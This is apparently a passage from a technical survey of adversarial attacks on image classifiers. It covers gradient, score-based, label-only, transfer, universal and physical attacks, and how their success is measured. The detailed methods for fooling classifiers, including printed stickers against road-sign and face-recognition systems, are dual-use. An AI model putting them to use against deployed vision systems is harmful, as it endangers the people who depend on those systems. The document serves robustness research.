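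Cinà and colleagues describe the attack's step as the one that most increases a linear approximation of the loss within a ball of a given size, so its form depends on the norm that defines the ball. For L∞, the step moves every pixel by the full amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. For L2, it is $\varepsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$, where $g$ is the gradient, and *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) calls this version the fast gradient method. For L1, the step changes only the pixel with the largest gradient, by the full amount. An iterative attack using this step would update one pixel at a time, so practical L1 attacks spread each step over several pixels.

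Wei and colleagues criticise FGSM for treating all pixels equally although their gradients differ. Whether this is a fault depends on the norm. In L∞, changing an unimportant pixel as much as the others does not make the perturbation any larger, and for a linear model FGSM moves in the best direction. In L2, every changed pixel adds to the perturbation's size, so FGSM changes the image more than it needs to. On the two-pixel model, its perturbation at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ has an L2 size of 0.42, but a step of 0.4 along the weights would have reached the boundary. The excess is much greater with hundreds of pixels, many of them with gradients near zero.

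### Many small steps: the iterative method and PGD

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio turned FGSM into an iterative attack in 2016. Their basic iterative method (BIM) takes small steps of size $\alpha$, computes a new gradient after each one, and clips the total change to the budget:

$$x_t = x + \text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(x_{t-1} - x + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla L(x_{t-1}, y)\big)\Big)$$

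A second clip keeps the pixels between 0 and 1. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made the standard attack for adversarial training, uses the same update for L∞. For L2, it steps along the normalised gradient and, if the total change is longer than $\varepsilon$, scales that change back to length $\varepsilon$. Cinà and colleagues describe PGD as starting from the original image, but Madry's group started from a random point inside the ball. A random start lets an attacker run the attack several times and keep the best result.

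On the two-pixel model, the extra steps don't improve the attack, because the gradient's direction never changes. Three steps of 0.1 lower the score from 2 to 1.3, then 0.6, then −0.1, and end at the same image as FGSM with a budget of 0.3.

### What a single step loses

In a deep network, the gradient's direction changes with the input. Suppose that, as an image brightens by an amount $t$, the margin follows the curve $30(t-0.2)^2 - 0.2$. The margin starts at 1 and is negative only between about $t = 0.12$ and $t = 0.28$. FGSM with a budget of 0.3 moves directly to $t = 0.3$, where the margin is 0.1, and fails. With a budget of 0.2 it would have succeeded. An iterative attack with steps of 0.1 succeeds with either budget, because its second step reaches $t = 0.2$, where the margin is negative. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) points out that a step of fixed size leaves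 most of the ball unexplored.

Measurements on MNIST are consistent with this. Wei and colleagues repeated the FGSM step and recorded average success rates over the ten digits of 16% after one iteration, 84% after three and 97% after five. They give the step size as 0.005, probably a misprint for 0.05. Elsewhere in the paper, a single step of 0.05 succeeds on fewer than 35% of the images of any digit, and a step ten times smaller could hardly do as well. Their table for the smaller step lists a rate of 32.5% for the "1"s.

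Three iterations fooled the network on 75% of the "2"s and, if each step was 0.05, changed no pixel by more than 0.15. A single step of 0.2 fooled it on 77%, so iteration was nearly as effective with three quarters of the maximum change per pixel. Five iterations could change a pixel by 0.25, so part of the rise to 97% may come from the larger change.

A targeted attack can also fail by taking too long a step, which passes through the wanted class into a different one. Suppose that when an image is brightened by $t$, the logits of classes A, B and C are 1, $5t$ and $10t - 1.75$. The label is A up to $t = 0.2$, B from there to 0.35, and C beyond. An attacker who wants B and takes one step of 0.4 gets C, with logits of 1, 2 and 2.25. This would count as a success for an untargeted attack. Steps of 0.08 reach B on the third step, at 0.24. An iterative attack that landed at 0.4 could still recover,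 because reducing $t$ from there lowers the loss for B.

Wei and colleagues found the same pattern on a real digit. An untargeted step of 0.1 turned a "1" into a "7", and a step of 0.2 in the same direction turned it into an "8". When they used targeted FGSM on a "1", it reached "8" with a step of 0.1, "7" with 0.15, and "2" and "3" with 0.3. It never reached "0", "4", "5", "6" or "9" at any step size from 0.1 to 0.4.

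Even the iterative version, which takes small steps, failed in the hardest of these cases. It turned none of the 1,135 test images of "1" into a "0". Wei and colleagues suggest that the crafting rule may need refining, which seems right, because Szegedy's group had used a different optimiser on other networks and found a faint perturbation for every image they tried. The failure is better evidence that this attack is limited by its sign rule and number of steps than that no adversarial examples exist.

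### A few pixels at a time: the saliency-map attack

Papernot and colleagues published a targeted attack in 2015 that keeps the number of altered pixels small. It starts from the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class output $F_k$ with respect to every pixel. Each pixel $i$ then gets a saliency value for the target class $t$:

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{k \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_k}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\displaystyle\sum_{k \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_k}{\partial x_i}\right| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

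A pixel scores highly if brightening it raises the model's output for the target class and lowers the combined output for the other classes. The attack sets the highest-scoring pixel to full white, recomputes the scores and repeats until the model outputs the target class or the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels. Wei and colleagues set this limit at 15% of the pixels, or about 118 of the 784 in an MNIST image.

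Few pixels pass both tests on their own. The usual version of the attack therefore considers pairs of pixels, sums each derivative over the two pixels, and picks the pair whose sums give the best product. A pair can then pass even if one of its pixels narrowly fails a test. However, this means searching up to 306,936 pairs in an MNIST image.

The outputs $F_k$ can be logits or probabilities. Probabilities always add up to 1, so whatever the target gains, the other classes lose. The two conditions then become one, and the saliency is the square of the target's derivative. With logits, the second factor adds information because the first doesn't determine it.

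Wei and colleagues follow one such attack from "1" to "8" over ten steps. In the first eight steps, the logit of "1" fell from 788 to 94, while the probabilities didn't visibly change from 1 for "1" and 0 for everything else. The label became "4" at the ninth step and "8" at the tenth, with 99.3% probability. Wei and colleagues call attacks on probabilities and attacks on logits equivalent, but this run is evidence against that, because for most of the steps the probabilities were so saturated that their gradient would have been almost zero.

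The attack's weak point is its step, which sets a pixel to full white. This is often a larger change than necessary, and people may notice it in colour photographs. A version that can only brighten pixels also misses every solution that requires darkening. On the two-pixel model, both pixels have a saliency of zero, so the attack can't start.

### Straight to the boundary: DeepFool

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016, looks for the smallest L2 change. It treats the model as linear at the current image and jumps to the place where the linear version has its boundary. For two classes the jump is

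$$r = -\frac{s(x)}{\|\nabla s(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla s(x)$$

On the two-pixel model this is −(2/25)(3, 4), or (−0.24, −0.32), which is the exact answer after computing one gradient. This change puts the image on the boundary, so DeepFool enlarges the total change by 2% to cross it. The score becomes −0.04, and the size of the change is 0.408.

With more than two classes, the attack estimates the distance to each rival class by dividing the margin by the length of the margin's gradient, then moves the input toward the nearest. The nearest rival may not be the one with the second-largest logit. For example, a rival whose logit is 1 point behind and whose margin has a gradient of length 2 is 0.5 away, while one that is 2 points behind with a gradient of length 5 is only 0.4 away.

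In a deep network, the first jump usually misses the boundary because the boundary is curved, so DeepFool linearises again from the new point and jumps again. It usually needs few gradients. But it takes the shortest jump from the latest point each time, without accounting for the distance from the original image, so the total perturbation can be longer than necessary.

### Trading size against error: Carlini–Wagner

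Carlini and Wagner put the size of the perturbation and the misclassification into one objective in 2017. With $m$ for the difference of logits, the untargeted L2 version is

$$\min_r \; \|r\|_2^2 + c\,\max\big(m(x+r),\, -\kappa\big)$$

The second term is a penalty that falls with the margin until the wrong class leads by $\kappa$, then stays constant. Cinà and colleagues print the objective with a minimum instead of the maximum, which must be a mistake, because the penalty would then stay constant until the attack had already succeeded. The constant $c$ weights the penalty relative to the size of the perturbation.

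In the two-pixel model, the attack fails if $c$ is too small. With $\kappa = 0$ and a small $c$, the best perturbation is $-(c/2)(3, 4)$. At $c = 0.1$ this is (−0.15, −0.2), which leaves a score of 0.75 and doesn't fool the model. At $c = 0.16$ the perturbation reaches the boundary, at a distance of 0.4, and larger values of $c$ don't change it. With $\kappa = 1$ the attack has to push the score to −1, so the distance grows to 0.6 and $c$ has to be at least 0.24.

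Nobody knows the right $c$ for a deep network beforehand, and it differs between images, so Carlini and Wagner run the optimisation several times to find the smallest constant that works. They use Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel, and write every altered pixel as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$, which lies between 0 and 1. The attack can therefore change $w$ freely without leaving the range of valid images. Their L0 version repeatedly runs the L2 attack and freezes the pixels that matter least. Their L∞ version penalises only the changes above a threshold, which it gradually lowers.

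The method is slow because of the outer search, and several later attacks are attempts to get rid of it.

### Changing the size term: EAD and σ-zero

EAD, the elastic-net attack that Chen and colleagues published in 2018, adds an L1 term to the objective:

$$\min_r \; c\,\max\big(m(x+r),\, -\kappa\big) + \beta\|r\|_1 + \|r\|_2^2$$

When $\beta = 0$, this is the Carlini–Wagner attack. The L1 term has a kink at zero, which ordinary gradient steps handle badly, so EAD follows each gradient step with a shrinkage step. This step resets every pixel whose change is smaller than a threshold to its original value and moves the others towards their original values by the same threshold. Many entries of the resulting perturbation are exactly zero. On the two-pixel model, a deliberately large $\beta$ of 3 with $c = 1$ gives (0, −0.5), the smallest perturbation in L1.

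L0 is harder still, because a count of changed pixels has no useful gradient. An infinitesimal change to a pixel's value leaves the count as it was, unless the pixel was unchanged before. σ-zero, a 2024 attack by Cinà and colleagues, replaces the count with a smooth approximation:

$$\hat{\ell}_0(r) = \sum_i \frac{r_i^2}{r_i^2 + \sigma}$$

With $\sigma = 0.001$, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of a pixel and a change of 0.001 counts as 0.001. The attack lowers the margin and this count together. After each step, it sets changes below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the image fools the model and lowers it while the image doesn't.

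### Adjusting the balance during the run: PDPGD

Matyasko and Chau's primal-dual attacks of 2021 keep the idea of a weighted sum but adjust the weight as they go. They work with

$$\|r\|_p + \lambda\, m(x+r)$$

The attack alternates between a step on $r$ to lower this sum and a step on the multiplier $\lambda$. The multiplier rises while the model is still right, which gives misclassification more weight, and falls once the model is wrong, which leaves room to shrink the perturbation. With the squared L2 norm as the size term, $\lambda$ would settle at 0.16 on the two-pixel model. The Carlini–Wagner attack has to find this constant by repeated runs.

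The simpler variant, PDGD, uses ordinary gradients and works for L2. PDPGD handles the norm with a proximal step, a formula that gives the best compromise between staying near the current perturbation and making it smaller. For L1, this step is the same shrinkage that EAD uses, and other formulas cover L0, L2 and L∞. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) replaced PDPGD's default L0 formula with a smoother one to get sparser perturbations. ALMA, another attack from 2021, adjusts its multiplier in a similar way with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a further penalty term to keep the search stable.

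### Moving the budget: DDN and FMN

Running a fixed-budget attack at several budgets can also find a minimum distance. Cinà and colleagues do this in their benchmark. For L∞, they start at 1/255, double the budget until the attack succeeds, and then keep halving the remaining interval, for ten runs in total. On the two-pixel model, the attack first succeeds on the eighth run, with a budget of 128/255. After the tenth run, the smallest distance found is 80/255, or 0.314, compared with a true minimum of 0.286. For a deep network, each run is a full attack that requires many gradients.

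Decoupled direction and norm (DDN), which Rony and colleagues published in 2019, adjusts the perturbation budget during a single run. It takes a step along the normalised gradient and then rescales the whole perturbation to the current radius. If the image already fools the model, the next radius is 5% smaller; otherwise it is 5% larger. The gradient thus determines only the perturbation's direction, and the attack needs no constant $c$. On the two-pixel model, the direction is right from the start, and the radius shrinks from about 1 to just below 0.4 in roughly twenty steps. It then hovers around that value while the attack keeps the smallest perturbation that fooled the model.

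DDN works only for L2 and uses cross-entropy. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), by Pintor and colleagues (2021), extends the idea to L0, L1, L2 and L∞ and uses the difference of logits. Until FMN finds a first adversarial example, it sets the radius to the linear model's estimate, which is the margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient. On the two-pixel model this gives 0.4, 0.286 or 0.5 at once, depending on the norm, whereas DDN needs some twenty steps. Later the radius shrinks and grows as in DDN, but by smaller and smaller amounts, so the search settles. FMN can also start from an image of another class and move back towards the original.

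### Staying close to the original: FAB

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein published in 2020, corrects two faults of DeepFool. First, it accounts for the pixel limits when it computes the jump. If the second pixel of the example image were 0.3 and the score still 2, that pixel couldn't fall by the 0.5 that the L1 solution requires. The best perturbation would lower it to zero and change the first pixel enough to remove the remaining 0.8 points of the score, for a total change of 0.567.

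FAB computes two jumps to the same estimated boundary, one from the current point and one from the original image, and moves to a weighted average of the two. The second jump, which DeepFool lacks, pulls the search back towards the original. Whenever the current image fools the model, FAB also moves it a tenth of the way back to the original and continues from there. It works with the L1, L2 and L∞ norms and can restart from random points. It needs the gradient of every class's logit, which takes a lot of computation with 1,000 classes.

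### Choosing the step size automatically: APGD

In PGD, the user must choose a step size. If it is too large, the attack bounces around inside the ball, and if it is too small, the attack doesn't get far enough. Either mistake makes a model look more robust than it is. Auto-PGD (APGD), also by Croce and Hein in 2020, starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks progress at set points. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the previous check. After halving, it returns to the best image so far.

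Each update also includes part of the previous move (momentum). APGD can use cross-entropy or the difference-of-logits ratio as its loss; Croce and Hein introduced the ratio alongside APGD. A 2021 version for L1 changes several pixels in each step and projects exactly onto the set of images that satisfy both the L1 budget and the pixel limits.

### Two attacks from 2026

Recent attacks still change one or two parts of the same loop. Scionis and colleagues turned APGD into a minimum-norm attack, APGD_min, for L1, L2 and L∞. It takes its first radius from the same linear estimate as FMN. It shrinks the radius towards the size of the best perturbation so far after a success, and expands the radius after a failure. The step size grows and shrinks with the radius, and at each checkpoint the attack halves the step and returns to the best adversarial example. For L2 and L∞ these are the only changes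 to APGD. One run now produces a distance, whereas APGD would need a run at every budget.

Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), by Liu and colleagues, keeps PGD's update and changes the loss. It has a fixed budget and works in stages, each of which starts from the image that the previous one produced. The first stage only lowers the probability of the true class. In stage $n$, while the attack is still failing, the loss to be raised is in essence

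$$\frac{p_\tau - p_y}{p_\tau - p_{(n)}}$$

where $\tau$ is the strongest wrong class and $p_{(n)}$ is the $n$-th largest probability. The attack can raise this ratio by closing the gap to the true class or by taking probability from a lower-ranked class. Take the failed image from the comparison of losses above. If two percentage points move from the third-ranked class to class 6, the cross-entropy doesn't change at all, but this loss rises from −0.96 to −0.62. After the last stage the attack starts again with the first. A run of 100 steps consists of two cycles of five stages with ten steps each.

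SDM failed on 20 of the 190 images on which plain PGD had failed and the Carlini–Wagner loss had succeeded. This comparison favours SDM over PGD because the images were chosen for PGD's failure on them. In Liu and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 figures, APGD has a slightly higher success rate than SDM from 16/255 upwards, although they claim that SDM has the highest rate at every budget. They acknowledge that they chose SDM's division into cycles, stages and steps by trial and error and that it may need new tuning for other networks, a difficulty that APGD was meant to remove.

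### The attacks by part

In the table, CE, DL and DLR are the three losses defined above.

| Attack | Goal | Norms | Loss | Update | Step schedule | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | fixed budget | L∞ | CE | sign of the gradient | single step | original |
| BIM | fixed budget | L∞ | CE | sign step, then clipping | constant | original |
| PGD | fixed budget | L2, L∞ | CE | steepest step, then projection | constant | random or original |
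| APGD | fixed budget | L1, L2, L∞ | CE or DLR | projected step, with momentum for L2 and L∞ | halves when progress stalls | random |
| SDM | fixed budget | L2, L∞ | true-class probability, then a ratio of probability gaps | PGD step | constant | result of the previous stage |
| Saliency map | minimum norm | L0 | logits or probabilities of all classes | one or two pixels set to white | none | original |
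| DeepFool | minimum norm | L2 | DL | jump to the estimated boundary | set by the estimate | original |
| Carlini–Wagner | minimum norm | L0, L2, L∞ | DL plus size | Adam, repeated for several $c$ | constant | original |
| EAD | minimum norm | L1 | DL plus L1 and L2 size | gradient step, then shrinkage | polynomial decay | original |
| DDN | minimum norm | L2 | CE | normalised step, rescaled to a moving radius | cosine decay | original |
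| FAB | minimum norm | L1, L2, L∞ | DL | jump to the estimated boundary, pulled towards the original | set by the estimate | original or random |
| FMN | minimum norm | L0, L1, L2, L∞ | DL | normalised step, projected onto a moving radius | cosine decay | original or another class |
| PDPGD | minimum norm | L0, L1, L2, L∞ | DL with a moving multiplier | gradient step, then proximal step | decay | original |
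| σ-zero | minimum norm | L0 | DL plus a smooth pixel count | normalised step, then thresholding | cosine decay | original |
| APGD_min | minimum norm | L1, L2, L∞ | CE or DLR | APGD step with a moving radius | follows the radius, halves at checkpoints | random restarts available |

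## Attacks without access to the gradient

An attacker without the model's weights can't compute its gradients by backpropagation and must find a direction some other way. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore classify attacks by the information they use, which is more precise than "white-box" and "black-box". Three of their categories don't need the gradient of the model under attack:

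- Score-based attacks use the probability or logit of each class.
- Decision-based attacks use only the final label.
- Transfer-based attacks use a substitute model and may need no answers from the target at all.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

Scores shift slightly when a pixel changes, so an attacker can measure the slope directly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, raise and lower one pixel value $x_i$ by a tiny amount $\eta$ and compare the results:

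$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{h(x + \eta e_i) - h(x - \eta e_i)}{2\eta}$$

Here $h$ is the function the attack follows, and $e_i$ is the vector with 1 at position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. The two-pixel model of the previous section has the score $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 2.6$. At the image (0.6, 0.7), raising and lowering the first pixel by 0.01 gives scores of 2.03 and 1.97. The difference of 0.06, divided by 0.02, is 3, which is the first weight. Two more queries that change the second pixel in the same way give the second weight, 4.

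Many services return probabilities, not logits. ZOO therefore uses the difference between the log probabilities of two classes, which equals the difference between their logits because the softmax denominator cancels. The attacker can then use the Carlini–Wagner loss without access to the model's internals.

Each pair of queries gives the slope for only one pixel value, so an image with $d$ values needs $2d$ queries for a single gradient, which backpropagation computes in one backward pass. An MNIST digit needs 1,568 queries and a CIFAR-10 image needs 6,144. Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 values, so it needs 536,406 queries. Run one after another at 20 milliseconds each, these would take about three hours, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

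ZOO picks a random batch of 128 pixel values, estimates their slopes and updates only those, which avoids computing the full gradient. For large images, it first searches for a coarse perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels, which it enlarges to fit the image. When progress stalls, it moves to a finer grid and concentrates on the regions where the coarse perturbation changed most. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that the attack is about as effective as the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack, but slower.

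### Random search

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of estimating slopes. The attack proposes a random change, uses one query to test it and keeps it if the margin falls. Suppose it attacks the two-pixel model with an L∞ budget of 0.3 and begins by brightening the first pixel and darkening the second, each by 0.3. The score drops from 2 to 1.7. If the next proposal darkens the first pixel by 0.3 instead of brightening it, the score becomes −0.1 and the attack has succeeded in two queries, whereas finite differences would have needed four just to estimate the gradient.

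For L∞, the attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifting every colour channel up or down by the full budget. Each later step picks a square at a random position and gives each colour channel inside it a new random shift of the same size. On a 299-by-299 image, the squares shrink from 67 pixels wide to 4 over 10,000 queries.

On Inception-v3, with a budget of 0.05, the attack failed on 0.3% of the images and needed 197 queries on average when it succeeded. Estimating one full gradient by finite differences would take about 2,700 times as many. On VGG-16, the median was one query, so the stripes alone were usually enough. These were untargeted attacks on undefended networks, the easiest setting for an attacker.

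Even with one query per step, the attack can need more queries in total for larger images, because most random changes to a large image are useless. The convergence guarantee that Andriushchenko and colleagues prove for a variant of the attack depends on the number of pixel values. Much of the reduction in queries comes from proposing changes that image networks are sensitive to. In a test on the network ResNet-50, changing scattered pixels with independent random signs took 401 queries on average, while changing squares with one sign per colour channel took 73.

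Squares work well because the first layer of a convolutional network applies small filters at every position. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels fits entirely inside a 6-by-6 square of altered pixels at 16 positions. If the same 36 pixels form a 3-by-12 strip, it fits at 10 positions, and if they form a 2-by-18 strip, it doesn't fit at any.

Random search can beat attacks that use the gradient when the gradient is misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues used L2 perturbations of size up to 2 to attack an MNIST network that Madry's group had trained against L∞ perturbations. PGD with 100 random restarts left the network's accuracy at 59.8%, while a single run of Square Attack, which uses random search, reduced it to 16.7%.

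### Working from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels learns nothing from tiny changes to the original image, because the label stays the same and every finite difference is zero. Labels are informative only near the decision boundary. Decision-based attacks therefore begin with an image that the model already labels wrongly and move it towards the original.

The Boundary Attack, by Brendel and colleagues, starts an untargeted search from random noise and a targeted one from a picture of the wanted class. Each round has two moves:

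1. It takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original constant.
2. If the label is still wrong, it takes a small step towards the original, and keeps the result only if the label remains wrong.

Near a straight boundary, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the attack shortens the sideways steps. It also shortens the inward steps as they begin to fail, and stops when their length is close to zero.

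The Boundary Attack's perturbations are about as small as those of gradient attacks. On ResNet-50, their median squared size per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini–Wagner and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool. But the attack needed 1.2 million queries per image. Ten runs on one image also produced two clearly different perturbations of similar size, so which of several nearby errors an attack finds can depend on chance.

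Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, make use of the failed steps that the Boundary Attack throws away. Once a binary search has brought the image close to the boundary, they try $B$ random directions $u_b$ of length 1 and average them:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b$$

Here $\phi$ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right, and $\delta$ is a small distance. Directions that lead to errors add to the average and the others subtract from it, so the result points roughly straight across the boundary. The full method also subtracts the mean of $\phi$, which reduces noise when the image is slightly off the boundary. The attack moves along this direction, then runs another binary search towards the original.

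On the two-pixel model, suppose the attack starts at (0.6, 0), which the model misclassifies. A binary search towards the original input (0.6, 0.7) reaches the boundary at (0.6, 0.2), a distance of 0.5 from the original. With enough random directions, the average points along (−3, −4). A step of length 0.5 in that direction, with the second pixel clipped at 0 (black), leads to (0.3, 0). A second binary search from there reaches the boundary at (0.44, 0.32), a distance of 0.41 from the original, compared with the true minimum of 0.4.

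The estimate is much rougher for a real image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and if the boundary is flat, an average over 100 random directions typically makes an angle of about 89 degrees with the true direction. That is slightly better than chance, which is enough to make progress, but a large image requires many queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright found that their attack was still improving on ImageNet after 25,000 queries.

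HopSkipJump nevertheless finds much smaller perturbations than the Boundary Attack with the same number of queries. After 1,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 network, the median L2 distance was 0.56 for HopSkipJump and 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, it was 0.13 and 0.27. A later attack, *ADBA* (2024), uses fewer queries for the binary searches. It compares two directions by testing both at the same distance, without finding exactly where each one meets the boundary. If only one changes the label, that direction is better.

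### Transfer from a substitute model

An attacker who can't query the target can make adversarial examples for a different model and hope that they also fool the target. Szegedy and colleagues observed this kind of transfer between small MNIST networks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that from a few percent to almost 100% of examples transfer, depending on the models and the data.

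Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured how often adversarial examples transfer between five ImageNet networks, using 100 images that all five classified correctly. They optimised untargeted examples against one network at a time and tested them on the other four. Depending on the pair of networks, the one not used in the optimisation misclassified between 61% and 95% of the examples.

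These perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 on the 0–255 scale, whereas an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows at most 8. When Liu, Chen and colleagues kept the change below 2, the examples still fooled the network they were made for but transferred poorly. The smallest perturbation that fools a substitute only just crosses the substitute's decision boundary, and the target's boundary may lie a little further away. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner recommend a large $\kappa$ for transfer attacks, to push the image well past the boundary.

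Targeted examples made on one network almost never produced the chosen label on another. Liu, Chen and colleagues made a large proportion transfer by attacking several networks at once, since an image that fools every network in a varied group is less likely to depend on one network's peculiarities. They also found that the gradients of different networks are almost at right angles, although their decision boundaries align well. Agreement between local gradients therefore can't fully explain why examples transfer.

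A stronger attack on the substitute isn't always a better transfer attack. In the same experiments, a single step along the gradient failed on 1% to 5% of images even on the network it was made for, yet 75% to 93% of its examples fooled the others. Many small steps can fit the perturbation too closely to the substitute. The momentum iterative method, which Dong and colleagues published in 2018, tries to prevent this by accumulating gradients from earlier steps:

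$$g_t = \mu\, g_{t-1} + \frac{\nabla L(x_{t-1}, y)}{\|\nabla L(x_{t-1}, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_t = x_{t-1} + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g_t)$$

After each step, the attack clips the image to the budget as BIM does. Suppose the normalised gradient for one pixel is 0.3, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.1 over four steps. BIM alternately brightens and darkens the pixel, which ends where it began. With $\mu = 1$, the running totals are 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, so the momentum method brightens the pixel every time. It follows directions that persist over several points, which are more likely to affect other networks too.

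### One perturbation for many images

The attacks above fit each perturbation to one image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to almost any image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues construct one by going through a sample of images. Whenever the current pattern fails to fool the network on an image, they add the smallest change that makes it succeed, then shrink the total to keep it within the size limit. The pattern also fools networks with other architectures, which Vassilev and colleagues take as a hint that different models have similar decision boundaries.

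The two kinds of attack differ in the order of two operations:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|r\| \leq \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+r) \neq y\}\Big]}_{\text{one perturbation per image}} \;\geq\; \underbrace{\max_{\|r\| \leq \varepsilon}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+r) \neq y\}\Big]}_{\text{one perturbation for all}}$$

The two-pixel model correctly classifies the images (0.6, 0.7), with a score of 2, and (0.1, 0.075), with a score of −2. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, darkening the first image flips its label and brightening the second flips its label, so an attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each image succeeds on both. A universal attack applies the same perturbation to both images. No single perturbation can lower the first score and raise the second, so the universal attack succeeds on at most one.

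When a universal perturbation fools the model on an image, that image's minimum adversarial distance is within the budget, as with any successful attack. A failure is much weaker evidence about the distance, because the perturbation may have fit other images better, and one made for this image might have worked easily.

In a patch attack, the attacker may change a small region of the image by any amount but must leave the rest unchanged. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224-by-224 image, but its L∞ size can be 1, the maximum. The size and position of the region therefore define the attacker's limits, instead of the usual small L∞ ball. The condition on human perception also changes, since people may see the patch plainly as long as they still recognise the object.

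Attackers can print such changes. Vassilev and colleagues describe eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition systems and black and white stickers that mislead a road-sign classifier. A printed object has to work at different distances, angles and light levels, so its designer optimises the average result over many simulated views, a technique called expectation over transformation. Success on a single input can then be measured as a rate. A sticker that fools the classifier in 70 of 100 views of a sign has a success rate of 70% on that sign. A test with a single photograph could miss the attack or overstate how often it works.

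### Where the NIST taxonomy puts these attacks

The 2025 NIST taxonomy covers the same methods under evasion but arranges them differently:

| What the attacker uses | Examples | Place in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Class scores | ZOO, Square Attack | black-box, score-based |
| Final label | Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump | black-box, decision-based |
| A substitute model | ensemble and momentum attacks | separate heading, "Transferability of Attacks" |
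| Depends on the method | universal perturbations, physical objects | white-box |

The first two rows agree with Brendel's classification. Giving transfer its own heading makes sense because the attacker has full access to one model and perhaps none to the target. This heading fits less well with the taxonomy's diagram, which lists query access as the capability behind black-box evasion, even though a pure transfer attack sends no queries.

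The last row mixes two classifications. "Universal" and "printed" describe how many images or views a perturbation must work for, while "white-box" describes what the attacker knows. For example, an attacker can compute a universal pattern with full access to one network and then use it on another they know nothing about.

Some methods fit more than one category. Papernot and colleagues combine queries with transfer by querying the target to label synthetic images and training a substitute model on the answers. Vassilev and colleagues describe those queries as score-based, while Brendel and colleagues and Liu, Chen and colleagues describe them as requests for labels. An attacker who never sees a score could use the method if it needs only labels.

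Vassilev and colleagues also write that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That fits Square Attack's averages in the untargeted L∞ tests, but it doesn't hold for every kind of black-box attack. After 1,000 queries on ImageNet, HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted labels, still had a median L2 distance of 9.75 for untargeted attacks and 72 for targeted ones. On a 224-by-224 photograph, a distance of 72 is an easily visible change, with a root-mean-square size of nearly a fifth of the full brightness range.

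## Measuring an attack's effect and its cost

An attack fools the model more often if the attacker accepts larger changes to the image or a longer search, so a measure of its effect is hard to interpret without a measure of its cost. The cost includes the size of the changes, the risk that someone notices them, and the computing time.

### Success rate and robust accuracy

The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attacked inputs, but researchers don't agree on which inputs to count. Suppose a model correctly labels 800 of 1,000 test images, and an attack makes it mislabel 200 of those 800. Those 200 successes give a rate of 25% if only the 800 correctly labeled images are counted, and 20% if all 1,000 are.

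| What counts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Only images that the model first got right | 200/800 = 25% |
| All images, with the 200 original errors as successes | 400/1,000 = 40% |
| All images, with only the overturned answers as successes | 200/1,000 = 20% |

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, use the first convention. Cinà and colleagues use the second, which follows the corrupted-instance definition. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also divides by all samples. Its figure matches the second or the third row, depending on whether an image that was misclassified before the attack counts as successfully perturbed.

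In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) divide untargeted successes by the number of images the model first classified correctly, but targeted successes by the total number of images. One of the CIFAR-10 defences they tested gets only 66.3% of unaltered images right, and they draw each target at random from the nine wrong classes, so the model should give about 3.7% of images their target label before any attack. The effect would be larger if original errors counted as untargeted successes. An attack that changes nothing would then score 33.7% on this defence and 5.9% on another that gets 94.1% of unaltered images right.

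Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still labels correctly under attack. If the success rate covers only images that were right at first, the two are related by

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate})$$

In the example this is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. A model with 95% clean accuracy that loses 60% of its correct answers has a robust accuracy of 38%, and so does a model with 76% clean accuracy that loses half of them. The same attack was less effective against the second model, but this difference doesn't show up in robust accuracy. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports success rates for that reason. Robust accuracy matters more to someone who has to rely on the model's answers.

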